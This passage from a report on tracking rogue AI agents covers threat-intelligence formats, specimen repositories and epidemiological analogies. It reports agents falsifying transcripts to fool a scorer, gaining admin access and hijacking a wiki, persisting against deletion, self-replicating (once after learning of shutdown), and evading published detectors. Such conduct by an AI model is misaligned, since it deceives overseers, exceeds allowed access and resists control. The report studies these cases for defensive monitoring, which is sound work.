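Two exchanges can combine their reports of suspected AI agents only if each one's software can read the other's files. Cyber defenders mostly rely on four standards for this. STIX is a language for describing threats, and TAXII is a method for sending those descriptions between computers. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and ATLAS is a similar catalogue of attacks that target or exploit AI systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, publishes both catalogues.

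### How the standards fit together

STIX describes a threat as a set of objects joined by named links. In an example from *DisCTI* (2026), one object represents a hacking group and another represents spearphishing, an email scam aimed at a chosen victim. A link between them records that the group uses the method. TAXII servers hold collections of these objects, and a member's computer can regularly check for new ones.

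ATT&CK sorts attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. For instance, stealing passwords is a tactic, and recording a victim's keystrokes is one technique for doing it. Each has an ID number, so two companies can refer to the same technique without agreeing on wording. MITRE distributes ATT&CK as STIX objects with some custom fields.

| Standard | Job | Version |
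|---|---|---|
| STIX | Describes a threat as linked objects | 2.1 |
| TAXII | Transports the descriptions | 2.1 |
| ATT&CK | Catalogues attackers' techniques | 20.1 |
| ATLAS | Catalogues attacks on and through AI systems | 2026.07 |

Both catalogues have recently added material on AI agents. In 2025, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add the first 14 agent-focused entries to ATLAS. They include planting false information in an agent's memory and using the agent's own tools to send out stolen data. Zenity also helped write an early 2026 addition on attackers' use of AI services' programming interfaces. ATT&CK version 20, from October 2026, added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

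ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in research. The higher ratings are "demonstrated" and "realized", the latter for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. A catalogue of rogue agent behaviour would also need to distinguish research results from real incidents, because many of the most alarming examples come from laboratory tests.

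### Catalogues that assume an attacker

Every tactic in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes what an "adversary" is trying to do, but no adversary directed the OpenAI agents that took over DseWiki, the German programming wiki. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) draws a related distinction between cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, and "control incidents", in which an AI system is the source. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

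The catalogues are also poorly suited to describing agents that criminals direct. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. It matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK techniques, but found no ID for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, but it stood out because it had built software that let Claude run most of the operation.

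A CISA alert from 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, says these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change attackers' techniques. A defender blocking a stolen password may not need to know whether a person or an agent typed it, but someone counting autonomous agents does. Attack Flow, a format from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, connects the steps of an incident. It could record the order in which an agent acted, but someone would still have to find out who chose the steps.

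MITRE also changes its categories, which can distort trends. Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK version 18 and found "defense evasion", or avoiding detection, in 84.4% of the accounts. Version 19 split that category in two in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Anyone comparing the study with newer data would first have to reclassify the old observations, much as epidemiologists had to adjust for China's changing COVID-19 definitions.

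### Which indicators last

A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different code, so fingerprints expire quickly. Internet addresses do too, because an attacker can rent a new server within minutes. Behaviour usually lasts longer, since human attackers must learn new methods or build new tools to change it. The security analyst David Bianco made this point in 2013 with his "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks indicators by how much blocking them hinders attackers.

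Agents that write their own code make fingerprints even less useful. Suppose 1,000 agents each write a slightly different script to get past the same obstacle. Investigators could collect all 1,000 fingerprints and still fail to recognise the next agent's script, even if none of the agents was trying to hide.

Behaviour is a better basis for detection, but it can change too. Fetterman traces much of the OpenAI swarm's use of public websites to the limits of its test environment. The agents had no web browser, for example, so they looked for other services that could open pages for them. Agents with a browser would have less reason to do this. Retraining a model could also change the habits of all its agents at once, whereas human hackers are more likely to change one group at a time.

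Behavioural indicators also produce more false alarms than fingerprints, because harmless agents may pause, retry and label their work in the same way as rogue ones. Defenders should therefore give behavioural indicators an expiry date and check regularly whether they still work. STIX already has a field for the expiry date.

### The German wiki in STIX

The table illustrates how an investigator might have described the DseWiki takeover in early September 2026, before OpenAI confirmed its role. It uses object types from STIX 2.1, the current version of the standard published by the standards body OASIS.

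| Object | What it would contain | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Observed data | 15,000 edits between 24 May and 2 July | Source of the indicator |
| Infrastructure | DseWiki, used as a message board | Contains the observed data |
| Technique | ATT&CK T1102.002, two-way communication through a legitimate website | None of its own |
| Indicator | New accounts whose names refer to OpenAI | Points to the technique and the infrastructure |
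| Sighting | Accounts matching the indicator appeared on DseWiki | Points to the indicator, with the observed data as evidence |

Each object can also have a confidence score from 0 to 100. The investigator might give the observed data a score of 85, because anyone could check the wiki's edit history, and the indicator 50, because anyone can put a company's name in an account. When OpenAI confirmed the incident, the investigator could issue a new version of the indicator with a score of 85 and the same ID. Other people's software would then update its copy instead of counting a second case. But if two organisations had described the takeover separately, their objects would have different IDs, and somebody would have to link them as duplicates.

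Another wiki's moderator could use the description to search for similar account names. However, the technique fits only loosely, because ATT&CK describes an attacker communicating with a computer they have compromised, while these agents were communicating with one another. The infrastructure object also doesn't show that the wiki was a victim, so the investigator would need another object for its owner.

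The hardest part is recording who was responsible. STIX's "threat actor" object is for people and organisations that seem to have malicious intent, so using it would be unfair to OpenAI and a poor fit for the agents. The investigator could explain this in a free-text note, but software could not reliably sort or count cases from such notes.

### Facts that have no adequate field

Five facts that matter for rogue agents have no proper place in STIX:

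| Fact | Closest existing field | Problem | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model the agent used | Software name and version | Does not show whether the agent gave the name, an investigator inferred it or the developer confirmed it | An OpenAI model |
| How far people directed it | A threat actor's role | Describes the people or groups behind an attack, not how closely they supervised software | OpenAI set the task, and the agents chose to use the wiki |
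| Whether the developer knew | None | Can only go in a note | Probably from 21 June |
| Who controls the weights | None | An address shows where traffic came from, not who holds the model | OpenAI |
| Whether copies persist | Dates of first and last activity | A copy that has gone quiet looks the same as one that somebody deleted | No evidence of any |

The second fact distinguishes a rogue agent from a criminal's tool, and the last two help identify a self-sustaining agent. The field for human direction would also need an option for hidden instructions from an outside attacker. Every field would need to allow "unknown" as an answer and record who supplied the information. Otherwise, an outsider's guess about what a developer knew could look like an admission by the developer.

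Free-text notes may be good enough today, because an analyst can read the accounts of six incidents in an afternoon. Structured fields would matter more if hundreds of companies began to submit reports, or if analysts wanted to count the confirmed cases that involved copied weights.

### Extending STIX

An organisation can add missing fields to STIX by inventing a custom property or object, the older of two methods. Another organisation's software may not be able to interpret the addition, and OASIS has deprecated this method, so later versions of STIX might not support it.

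The newer method is an extension definition. Its author publishes a schema file that specifies each new field and the values it can hold, and every STIX object that uses the extension refers to the definition. OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) describes a shared online repository for these definitions. The committee in charge of STIX can also choose an extension as a candidate for inclusion in the standard.

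Publishing an extension doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, because recipients are free to ignore extensions that don't interest them. If the five facts were added as extra fields on STIX's existing "incident" object, older software could still read the incident's name and description, whereas it might skip a new "rogue agent" object entirely. Extending the incident object is probably the easiest place to start, since STIX 2.1 defines only a basic version of it and the OASIS draft already uses an extension of it as an example.

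No STIX extension for rogue agents appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest proposal, in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), is to extend STIX and TAXII to cover AI-specific threats. Its examples are attempts to corrupt a model and hidden instructions that manipulate one. Both are attacks on AI systems, so the proposal would need further fields for agents that misbehave without an attacker.

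Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a public dashboard, uses a simpler format. For each incident, it records the company, the agent, the technique and how the agent first got in. Where no ATT&CK entry technique has been mapped, it records "N/A". Anyone can download the data. Volunteers can fill in a table like this much more easily than a set of linked objects, and someone else could convert it to STIX later.

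### The quality of shared data

A common format makes data easier to exchange but does not make it complete or prompt. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading threat intelligence companies. For 22 hacking groups that both companies tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators overlapped. Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, long enough for an attacker to change addresses many times. The small overlap is a good reason to combine feeds, but it also suggests that each company missed most of the indicators there were to find.

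Preparing threat data also takes a lot of work. For *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 people at five organisations who routinely produce and share it. Most of the work was manual, and only three people used large language models for it. Seventeen said it was hard to avoid exposing sensitive information, 13 had trouble separating malicious traces from harmless ones, and seven had trouble converting data between formats. The paper also cites a finding that 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share what they learn.

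The researchers then tested three recent language models on evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attack campaigns. All three could turn an analyst's findings into STIX files without losing information. They were much worse at producing the findings, recovering only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence and sometimes making claims the evidence did not support. Vasan and colleagues conclude that an expert needs to review each step.

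Reports about rogue agents would probably be harder to prepare than these. An agent's instructions and logs can contain trade secrets, users' personal data and working passwords, and removing that information could also remove the evidence of what the agent was allowed to do.

### Do the catalogues help attackers?

Attackers and the AI models they use can also read detailed descriptions of techniques. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a laboratory, reported in June, where an attacker's AI agents searched security research for new techniques, matched them to known security frameworks, and then tested them against security products. The ideas came from published research, and the frameworks mainly helped to organise them.

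The same is probably true of most entries in ATT&CK, which draws on publicly reported attacks. The risk is greater for ATLAS entries rated feasible, since attackers may not have thought of them yet. A rogue agent with internet access could look up either catalogue, so leaving them out of its training data would give limited protection. It could also make models less useful to defenders. In Vasan and colleagues' tests, the models recognised some attack techniques that fixed rules had missed.

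Details of how defenders detect agents are more sensitive. The hacking agent Rouxii was far better at spotting decoy servers when its instructions listed their signs. An agent that knew which account names or timing patterns triggered an alarm could similarly avoid them.

Defenders could publish general descriptions of agents' behaviour and share the exact detection rules only with trusted groups, using labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol's AMBER. But volunteers and small websites, which were among the first to see the agents of 2026, would not receive those rules.

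## Shared repositories of specimens and malware samples

A shared description of a rogue agent records what one investigator concluded. To check that conclusion, others need a specimen, or preserved material from the case. Virologists exchange virus samples and genetic sequences, and security companies exchange malicious files. In both fields, people who hold specimens have often had good reasons not to share them.

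### GISAID's promise of credit

GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, opened in 2008 as a database of influenza sequences and later added other viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett, 2017) explains why laboratories had been withholding such data. Scientists feared that rivals would use their data to publish first. Governments feared trade losses, and poorer ones doubted that they could afford any vaccine developed from the data.

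In 2006, the main influenza database, at Los Alamos in the United States, kept sequences of H5N1 bird flu in a section that only some scientists could open. That year the Italian veterinary scientist Ilaria Capua turned down access and put her own sequence of a virus found in Nigerian birds in a public archive. More than 70 scientists then signed a letter calling for a new system. Peter Bogner, a studio executive who knew about media licensing, paid most of the cost of setting it up.

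Anyone who proves their identity can register with GISAID for free. The terms for its influenza database (GISAID, 2011) require users to credit both the laboratory that obtained the specimen and the one that sequenced it. Users must also make "best efforts" to collaborate with the laboratory that obtained the specimen, and may not share the data with anyone who has not registered. Depositors keep any rights they have in the data.

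The offer has attracted a lot of data. GISAID calculates that the average country shares about 90% of its COVID-19 virus sequences only through GISAID. Credit may not be the reason, since laboratories may also deposit sequences where their colleagues do. Some depositors have been promised more than credit. *A vaccine central in A(H5) influenza antigenic space confers broad immunity*, a bird flu study, committed its researchers to sharing the resulting viruses and serum with the laboratories that had supplied the sequences.

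### Disputes over access

GISAID can also suspend access without notice. In March 2023, it emailed a group of scientists to say it had suspended their accounts after a complaint from data generators affiliated with China's CDC (GISAID, 2023). The scientists had used the database for a report on the origin of COVID-19. GISAID restored their access a day after suspending it, according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025).

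A longer dispute began on 1 October 2025, when GISAID stopped updating the file of COVID-19 sequences that it had supplied since early 2020 to Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, report that GISAID cited limited resources and low demand for a related data package. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself, but the Nextstrain team replied that its methods changed too often for that and that it wanted to keep its own analyses clearly separate from other people's. Bedford and Neher's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) reports that the feed was still off in February.

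GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends its decisions to end four such feeds. GISAID alleges that one user shared a personal login and that another published a tool that let people download the data anonymously. If so, it had good reason to act, because it had promised depositors that it would know who was using their data. Its case against Nextstrain is weaker because it alleges no comparable breach, though it says Nextstrain's developer accepted the offer to run the software and never followed up.

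All four users kept their ordinary accounts, but public tools that track new variants need the data in bulk. A repository of agent specimens would have similar power over its users, so it would need to publish its grounds for cutting off access and let users appeal to an outside body.

Other sequence databases make different promises:

| Database | Who can use the data | Conditions | Main drawback |
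|---|---|---|---|
| GISAID | Registered users | Credit, efforts to collaborate, no passing on | One organisation can cut off access |
| INSDC, which links US, European and Japanese archives | Anyone, anonymously | None | Some laboratories are reluctant to deposit |
| Pathoplexus | Anyone | Depositors can restrict publication for a limited time | Much smaller |

*Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* calls INSDC's approach ideal in many respects, but only if laboratories are comfortable uploading their data. Many countries are not comfortable with this, so INSDC's COVID-19 data have geographical gaps. Pathoplexus tries to address the fear of being beaten to publication. According to PHA4GE's *Introducing Pathoplexus*, everyone can download the data immediately, but during the restricted period they can publish with it only if they involve the depositor.

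### Influenza samples in exchange for vaccines

Credit for sharing samples does little for a country that wants vaccines. Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza samples to a WHO network, which uses them to track the virus and recommend vaccine strains. Indonesia, which then had the most human cases of H5N1, stopped sending samples on 20 December 2006, and the refusal became an international dispute in 2007. Companies had been developing vaccines from Southeast Asian samples without consulting the countries that supplied them, and many of those countries could not afford the vaccines. Without Indonesia's samples, WHO could not fully track how the virus was spreading and changing.

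WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine manufacturer that wants samples from the network must sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO. The contract covers physical samples, so a company that works only from a downloaded sequence does not have to sign it.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is supposed to extend the bargain to other diseases and to genetic sequences. It cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that governments were close to agreeing in September on the basic steps. A country that detects a dangerous pathogen would assess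 the risk, notify WHO, and make samples and sequences available with permanent identifiers. Governments had not agreed whether these steps would be compulsory. Some developing countries refuse to accept a duty to share at the start of an outbreak if the benefits arrive only in a pandemic.

Under the African governments' proposal, national or regional bodies would hold the samples and data. Manufacturers would have to accept the data holder's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The talks in November ended without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

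### VirusTotal

Malware researchers have a much faster exchange. VirusTotal, which Google bought in 2012, lets anyone upload a suspicious file or web address. It calculates the file's fingerprint, runs the file through about 70 antivirus programs and shows which ones flagged it. VirusTotal keeps the file, and paying customers can search the collection and download samples. Antivirus companies have a reason to take part because they receive malicious files that their own products missed.

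People sometimes upload files that they should have kept private. In 2022 Germany's cybersecurity agency warned that organisations were automatically submitting email attachments, some of them confidential, to VirusTotal, where other customers could download them. The following year a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of the service's customers. A cautious user can search for a file's fingerprint without uploading the file, but this works only if someone else has already submitted the same file.

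Attackers also use VirusTotal. They can alter a program and resubmit it until few antivirus products detect it, or search for its fingerprint to learn whether a victim has found it. In 2014 the security researcher Brandon Dixon described watching state-linked hackers refine their tools on the site. Every upload gives defenders a copy, so many criminals have preferred scanners that promise not to share files, such as Scan4You, whose operator was sentenced to 14 years in prison in the United States in 2018.

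VirusTotal would be much less useful for identifying rogue agents than for identifying malware. A script that collects public statistics could pass every antivirus check, even if the agent that wrote it had no permission to run it. Some agents would leave no file to upload.

### What counts as a specimen of an agent

An agent has several parts, and different people usually hold them. The table lists six.

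| Specimen | Who usually holds it | What it reveals | Harm that release could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone if the model is downloadable | How the model behaves in new tests | Others could run a dangerous model, and nobody could recall it |
| Surrounding code | The developer or operator | The agent's tools and limits | Exposes trade secrets and weaknesses in the limits |
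| Instructions | The operator and often the model's provider | What people asked for and allowed | Exposes private data or test questions |
| Memory, meaning notes the agent saved for later | The operator or the owner of the computer it used | Its plans and what it had learned | Exposes stolen data and working passwords |
| Logs of actions and reasoning | The developer or operator; websites hold partial logs | What it did, in what order, and its stated reasons | Gives others its attack methods and victims' data |
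| Messages to other agents | Whoever runs the server or website | How the agents cooperated | Spreads ways around restrictions |

A model's weights are the closest equivalent to a virus sample, but they are a poor specimen on their own. Thousands of harmless agents may run on the same weights, and an investigator could not recreate the Hugging Face attack without also having the test instructions and the message board.

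Even investigators with unusual access may not get to examine a model's weights. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in that attack to an unreleased research model, which OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would respond in a different situation. They could still read what its agents had written, but such experiments could best explain the behaviour.

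### Two public datasets

The people who investigated DseWiki, the German programming wiki, and urlquery.net, the link-scanning service, released their data with their findings. Within hours of the wiki data's publication, Willison turned it into a 68-megabyte database that anyone could search in a browser. The tens of thousands of requests in Cable and colleagues' dataset let readers follow an agent from one failed attempt to the next.

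Both datasets consist of traces the agents left on other people's systems. Neither includes weights, full instructions or the agents' private reasoning, so the datasets are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. A reader can check the investigators' classifications but cannot recover information missing from the records.

Open release helped volunteers find further cases, including the RubyGems attack, but some of the wiki messages explain how to get around network restrictions. Willison's article reprints one of them, and future models could learn these methods if developers train them on web pages that contain the messages. The methods were already on a public wiki, so releasing the datasets probably added little risk, but the same would not be true of releasing messages from a private server.

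### Falsified transcripts

A specimen can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The agents had found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents hoped to fool an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI had not set one up to do so. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the AI classifier that searched for falsifications missed some. The investigators also could not rule out subtler tampering, which would be designed to be harder to spot. The 7% figure covers only agents that had used the message board, so it cannot be extended to OpenAI's agents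 in general.

A small selection of transcripts could easily hide the problem. If 7% contain falsifications, the chance that 20 randomly chosen transcripts contain none is

0.93²⁰ ≈ 23%

With 60 transcripts, the chance falls to about 1%. Even then, a reader would have to recognise a falsification on seeing it.

Other parts of the evidence also had weaknesses. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased some recent activity from the transcripts. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but they could not rule it out. Names on the board were not fully reliable. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had written a message.

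Police and laboratories protect physical evidence with a chain of custody. For AI agents, custody has to begin while the agent is still running, because the agent may tamper with the evidence. The developer would need to record the agent's actions from outside its environment and send the record to storage that the agent cannot change. Whoever collects the files should fingerprint each one and keep the original, so that others can detect later edits.

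A transcript falsified before it was fingerprinted would still match its fingerprint. Investigators therefore also need a record made by someone else, such as the victim's server logs, to compare with the agent's own. If the transcript shows a harmless command when the victim's server recorded an intrusion, one of the two records is wrong or incomplete.

### Open, tiered or secure access

The three designs below are illustrations of how a repository could balance these needs.

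| Design | Who can check the findings | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Nobody can take back a password or an attack method | Messages and logs from public websites, with passwords removed |
| Tiered access | Registered people who accept the terms | Users may leak data, and the custodian may exclude critics | Instructions, surrounding code and edited transcripts |
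| Secure facility | A few approved investigators | Whoever runs it can control what they see and publish | Weights, memory and complete transcripts |

Open release makes it easiest for outsiders to notice a mistake, but it offers the least protection to victims whose data appear in the logs. The repository would also have to keep an unedited copy of the logs and record each password it removed.

Tiered access would reduce the harm without limiting research to large institutions. GISAID's principle of treating users equally, whatever their scientific credentials, would be worth copying, because volunteers found several of the agent incidents of 2026. Registration would not stop a determined attacker from using a false identity or a stolen login, so the registration tier would be unsuitable for the weights of a dangerous model.

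The investigation at OpenAI suggests how a secure facility might work. The investigators read complete transcripts on the company's premises, under conditions OpenAI set. Their private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30. A facility run by an independent body could still protect trade secrets and let a second team repeat the analysis on the same files.

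None of these designs gives a developer much reason to deposit evidence against itself. Laboratories want scientific credit for discovering a virus, but few companies want credit for a rogue agent. The influenza bargain suggests a different incentive, making access depend on giving something back. For example, a repository could require any developer that wants to study other companies' specimens to tell victims who deposit logs, within a fixed time, whether its own agents were responsible. Under that rule, RubyGems might have had an answer months before outside investigators worked it out, if OpenAI had searched its records thoroughly and reported what it found.

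## Where the comparison with disease and malware breaks down

An AI agent with internet access could read the published criteria used to detect it and change its behavior in response, whereas a measles virus cannot respond to a case definition. Agents also differ from infections in how they multiply, who can stop them and how consistently they behave. Most of these differences weaken some part of a surveillance system designed for disease, but one makes monitoring easier.

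### Agents that can react to being watched

Pathogens adapt to countermeasures only through selection. If a laboratory test misses one variant of a virus, health officials will isolate fewer of its carriers, and it may spread further. Human hackers can respond much faster because they read security companies' reports and switch servers or tools. Cyber defenders already plan for informed opponents, so their methods suit AI agents better than epidemiologists' methods do.

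The evidence that agents react to publicity is thin. After the preliminary report on the Tencent-hosted fleet was published, Eicher and colleagues found a message in one of the agents' drop boxes that seemed to show agents knew about the report. But outsiders could also write to the drop boxes, so the message may not have come from an agent. The fleet also kept running for four more days, so the report did not make it stop.

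The evidence from DseWiki, the German programming wiki, is stronger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and an agent made a backup page to outlast the deletions and told the other agents where to find it. The agent did not need to know about any investigation, because it could see pages disappearing.

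Warnings meant for defenders can also help an agent attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI-driven worm at the University of Toronto. Three of the worm's target machines had flaws that became public only after its language model had finished training. The worm used published advisories to take full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

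Rogue agents can adapt to surveillance, which makes both detection and sharing harder. A drop in alarms could mean that there are fewer rogue agents or that they have learned to avoid the detector. Keeping a second detector secret can help distinguish the two. If, hypothetically, a published detector's monthly finds fell from 40 to 10 while a secret detector's stayed at 20, the agents would probably have learned to avoid the published one. Sharing details of a vulnerability could also help agents exploit it, so defenders can privately warn the owners of vulnerable systems before publishing the details.

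Selection could affect agents too if they began to copy themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection or making money would displace the rest. Over time, a monitor would find a smaller share of the agents, even if none of them had ever read about the monitor.

### What limits the growth of a population

For an infectious disease, the reproduction number R is roughly a product:

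R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

If a patient meets 10 people a day, infects 2% of them and is infectious for 7 days, then R, the average number of people each patient infects, is 1.4 and the outbreak grows. Officials can lower R by reducing contacts, vaccinating people or isolating patients sooner, and the outbreak shrinks if R falls below 1.

An agent can reach almost any machine on the internet, so contact is rarely what limits it. To add a working copy, it needs a powerful enough computer, access to that computer, and money unless it steals the computing time. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe growth using three quantities. The chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds is q, and κ is the average number that a success adds. The third, μ, is the share of existing agents lost in the time one attempt takes,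 for instance because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. The population grows when κq is greater than μ, which is the same as saying that

R = κq ÷ μ

is above 1. A copy counts only if it is running and can help to add more, so a stolen file of weights on a disk does not count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 10%, κ is 2 and μ is 25%. Then R = 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8, and the population shrinks. If defenders removed only 15% of the agents in the same time, R would be about 1.3 and the population would grow. Prompt removal can therefore contain a population even when defenders cannot prevent every break-in.

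Collaboration complicates this because agents that share discoveries may be more likely to succeed as their number grows. Suppose the chance of success is 10% in a group of ten and 15% in a group of 1,000. With the other numbers unchanged, R is 0.8 for the small group, which shrinks, and 1.2 for the large one, which grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

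The effect makes forecasts based on early counts less reliable, because a small population that is dying out is a poor guide to how a large one would behave. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments to estimate the tipping point. They offer the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. The model assumes that available machines do not run short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If 1,000 agents attracted much more attention than ten, μ would rise with their number and there might be no tipping point.

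### Bad behaviour can still be contagious

Contact matters more if what spreads is a way of behaving. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), from a Tencent security laboratory, suggest that an agent may rarely invent a forbidden shortcut but readily follow one that another agent has started. They tested this with 20 tasks. Agents took harmful actions 0–5% of the time on the normal versions, depending on the model, and 40–95% of the time when the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already in progress and told them to continue. Agents complied less often when simply asked to do the same harmful thing.

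Wu and colleagues also checked whether supposedly separate test runs could communicate. In one widely available testing tool, they passed messages between two runs through a default network connection. Another tool blocked this kind of connection by default.

These experiments show that a route for contagion can exist and that agents are susceptible, but they do not show an outbreak, because the researchers wrote the unsafe records with a modified model and inserted them directly. The findings of the investigation at OpenAI are consistent with contagion, since nearly all the agents that had spent several hours on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack. But agents already inclined to break rules may have been more likely to stay on the board.

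A monitor would need separate reproduction numbers for copies of agents and for unsafe strategies. OpenAI's agents spread methods to one another, but no one found a self-sustaining copy of an agent. Cutting the connections between test runs could stop methods from spreading this way, much as isolating patients stops the spread of disease, but it would not stop an agent that rented a new server.

### Copying in the laboratory

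Two experiments tested whether AI systems can make working copies of themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai that gave 32 models ten attempts each. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of its attempts. At Toronto, Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times on a simulated company network.

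| | Fudan | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Researchers told each system to copy itself | Researchers designed the worm to spread |
| Destination | A separate compartment on the same server, with login details supplied | 33 virtual machines, each with at least one exploitable vulnerability |
| Time allowed | Up to two hours for the largest models | Seven days |
| Opposition | None | No active defences |
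| Result | 11 of 32 models made a working copy | The worm reached 20.4 machines on average |

Only 44% of the Toronto worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but it kept spreading because other copies could try again. Its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. A constant reproduction number above 1 would have produced accelerating growth, so even in this favourable setting the worm did not spread like an early epidemic. In the main runs, its copies also relied on a pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its own language model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

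Neither experiment shows that a population could survive outside a laboratory. Both measured how well agents copy themselves when nobody is trying to remove the copies, which means μ in Crawley and Tanaka's model was close to zero. A real network would contain many well-protected machines, and some owners would notice that their processors were overloaded. Guan and colleagues acknowledge these limits but maintain that they have demonstrated a self-sustaining process. They showed that the parts work together, but not that agents could make copies faster than defenders removed them.

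The experiments also provide little evidence about whether agents would try to replicate uninstructed. Pan and colleagues report that in some cases a system copied itself without explicit instructions after learning of a planned shutdown, but they had built the scenario for that purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute showing that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

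### The developer as a source of data

An AI developer may hold a record of everything its agents have done, which no company has for a virus. The developer can record every instruction and action, calculate exposure exactly and stop thousands of agents at once. Monitoring by the developer could therefore be much more sensitive than anything available to a health agency. Malware authors may also have good records, but they rarely share them with the police.

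But developers can have the records and still miss the warnings in them, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Developers also have reasons not to report what they find.

The developer, the operator and the owner of the computers may also be different companies. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud* that Tencent attributed the agents on its cloud to tests of other companies' models. If that is right, Tencent had logs of the tests and the power to stop them, but the models' developers may have had neither.

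Source monitoring fails almost completely for models that anyone can download and for stolen ones. The Toronto worm used a downloadable model, so no AI company could have cut off its access. Pan and colleagues chose mostly downloadable models because a copy of an agent that calls a closed model stops working when the developer turns off the server.

For downloadable and stolen models, the duty to monitor would have to shift from developers to cloud companies and the owners of hijacked machines. They would see less than a developer does, and none of them could shut down every copy alone.

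Even complete logs need checking. Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators and that scientists have no reliable way to reduce the problem. The Toronto researchers knew that their worm could alter its own code, so they also inspected each machine directly and counted a copy only when the inspection and the worm's logs agreed.

### One model, many behaviours

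A laboratory can test for measles because measles viruses share stretches of genetic code. A model's weights are also a fixed code, but a website owner cannot see them, and they would not show whether a particular agent was rogue. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the same weights produced mostly safe or mostly harmful actions depending on what the agent had just read.

Different models can also behave alike. The agents on Tencent's cloud and OpenAI's agents both used urlquery.net, the link-scanning service, to open pages they could not reach directly. Closely matching virus sequences suggest that one patient infected another or that both caught the disease from a common source, but agents may behave similarly only because they faced the same obstacle.

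This variability makes it harder to define a case and to group cases into outbreaks. A case definition based on permissions can still work. To group cases, investigators can record the model, instructions and tools separately, and treat cases as linked only if there is evidence of contact, such as a shared message board or access key.

Health agencies deal with a milder version of the problem when they track influenza-like illness, which several viruses can cause. They can later have a laboratory test samples to identify the virus, but investigators of rogue AI agents may never get access to the developer's records.

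### Hours instead of weeks

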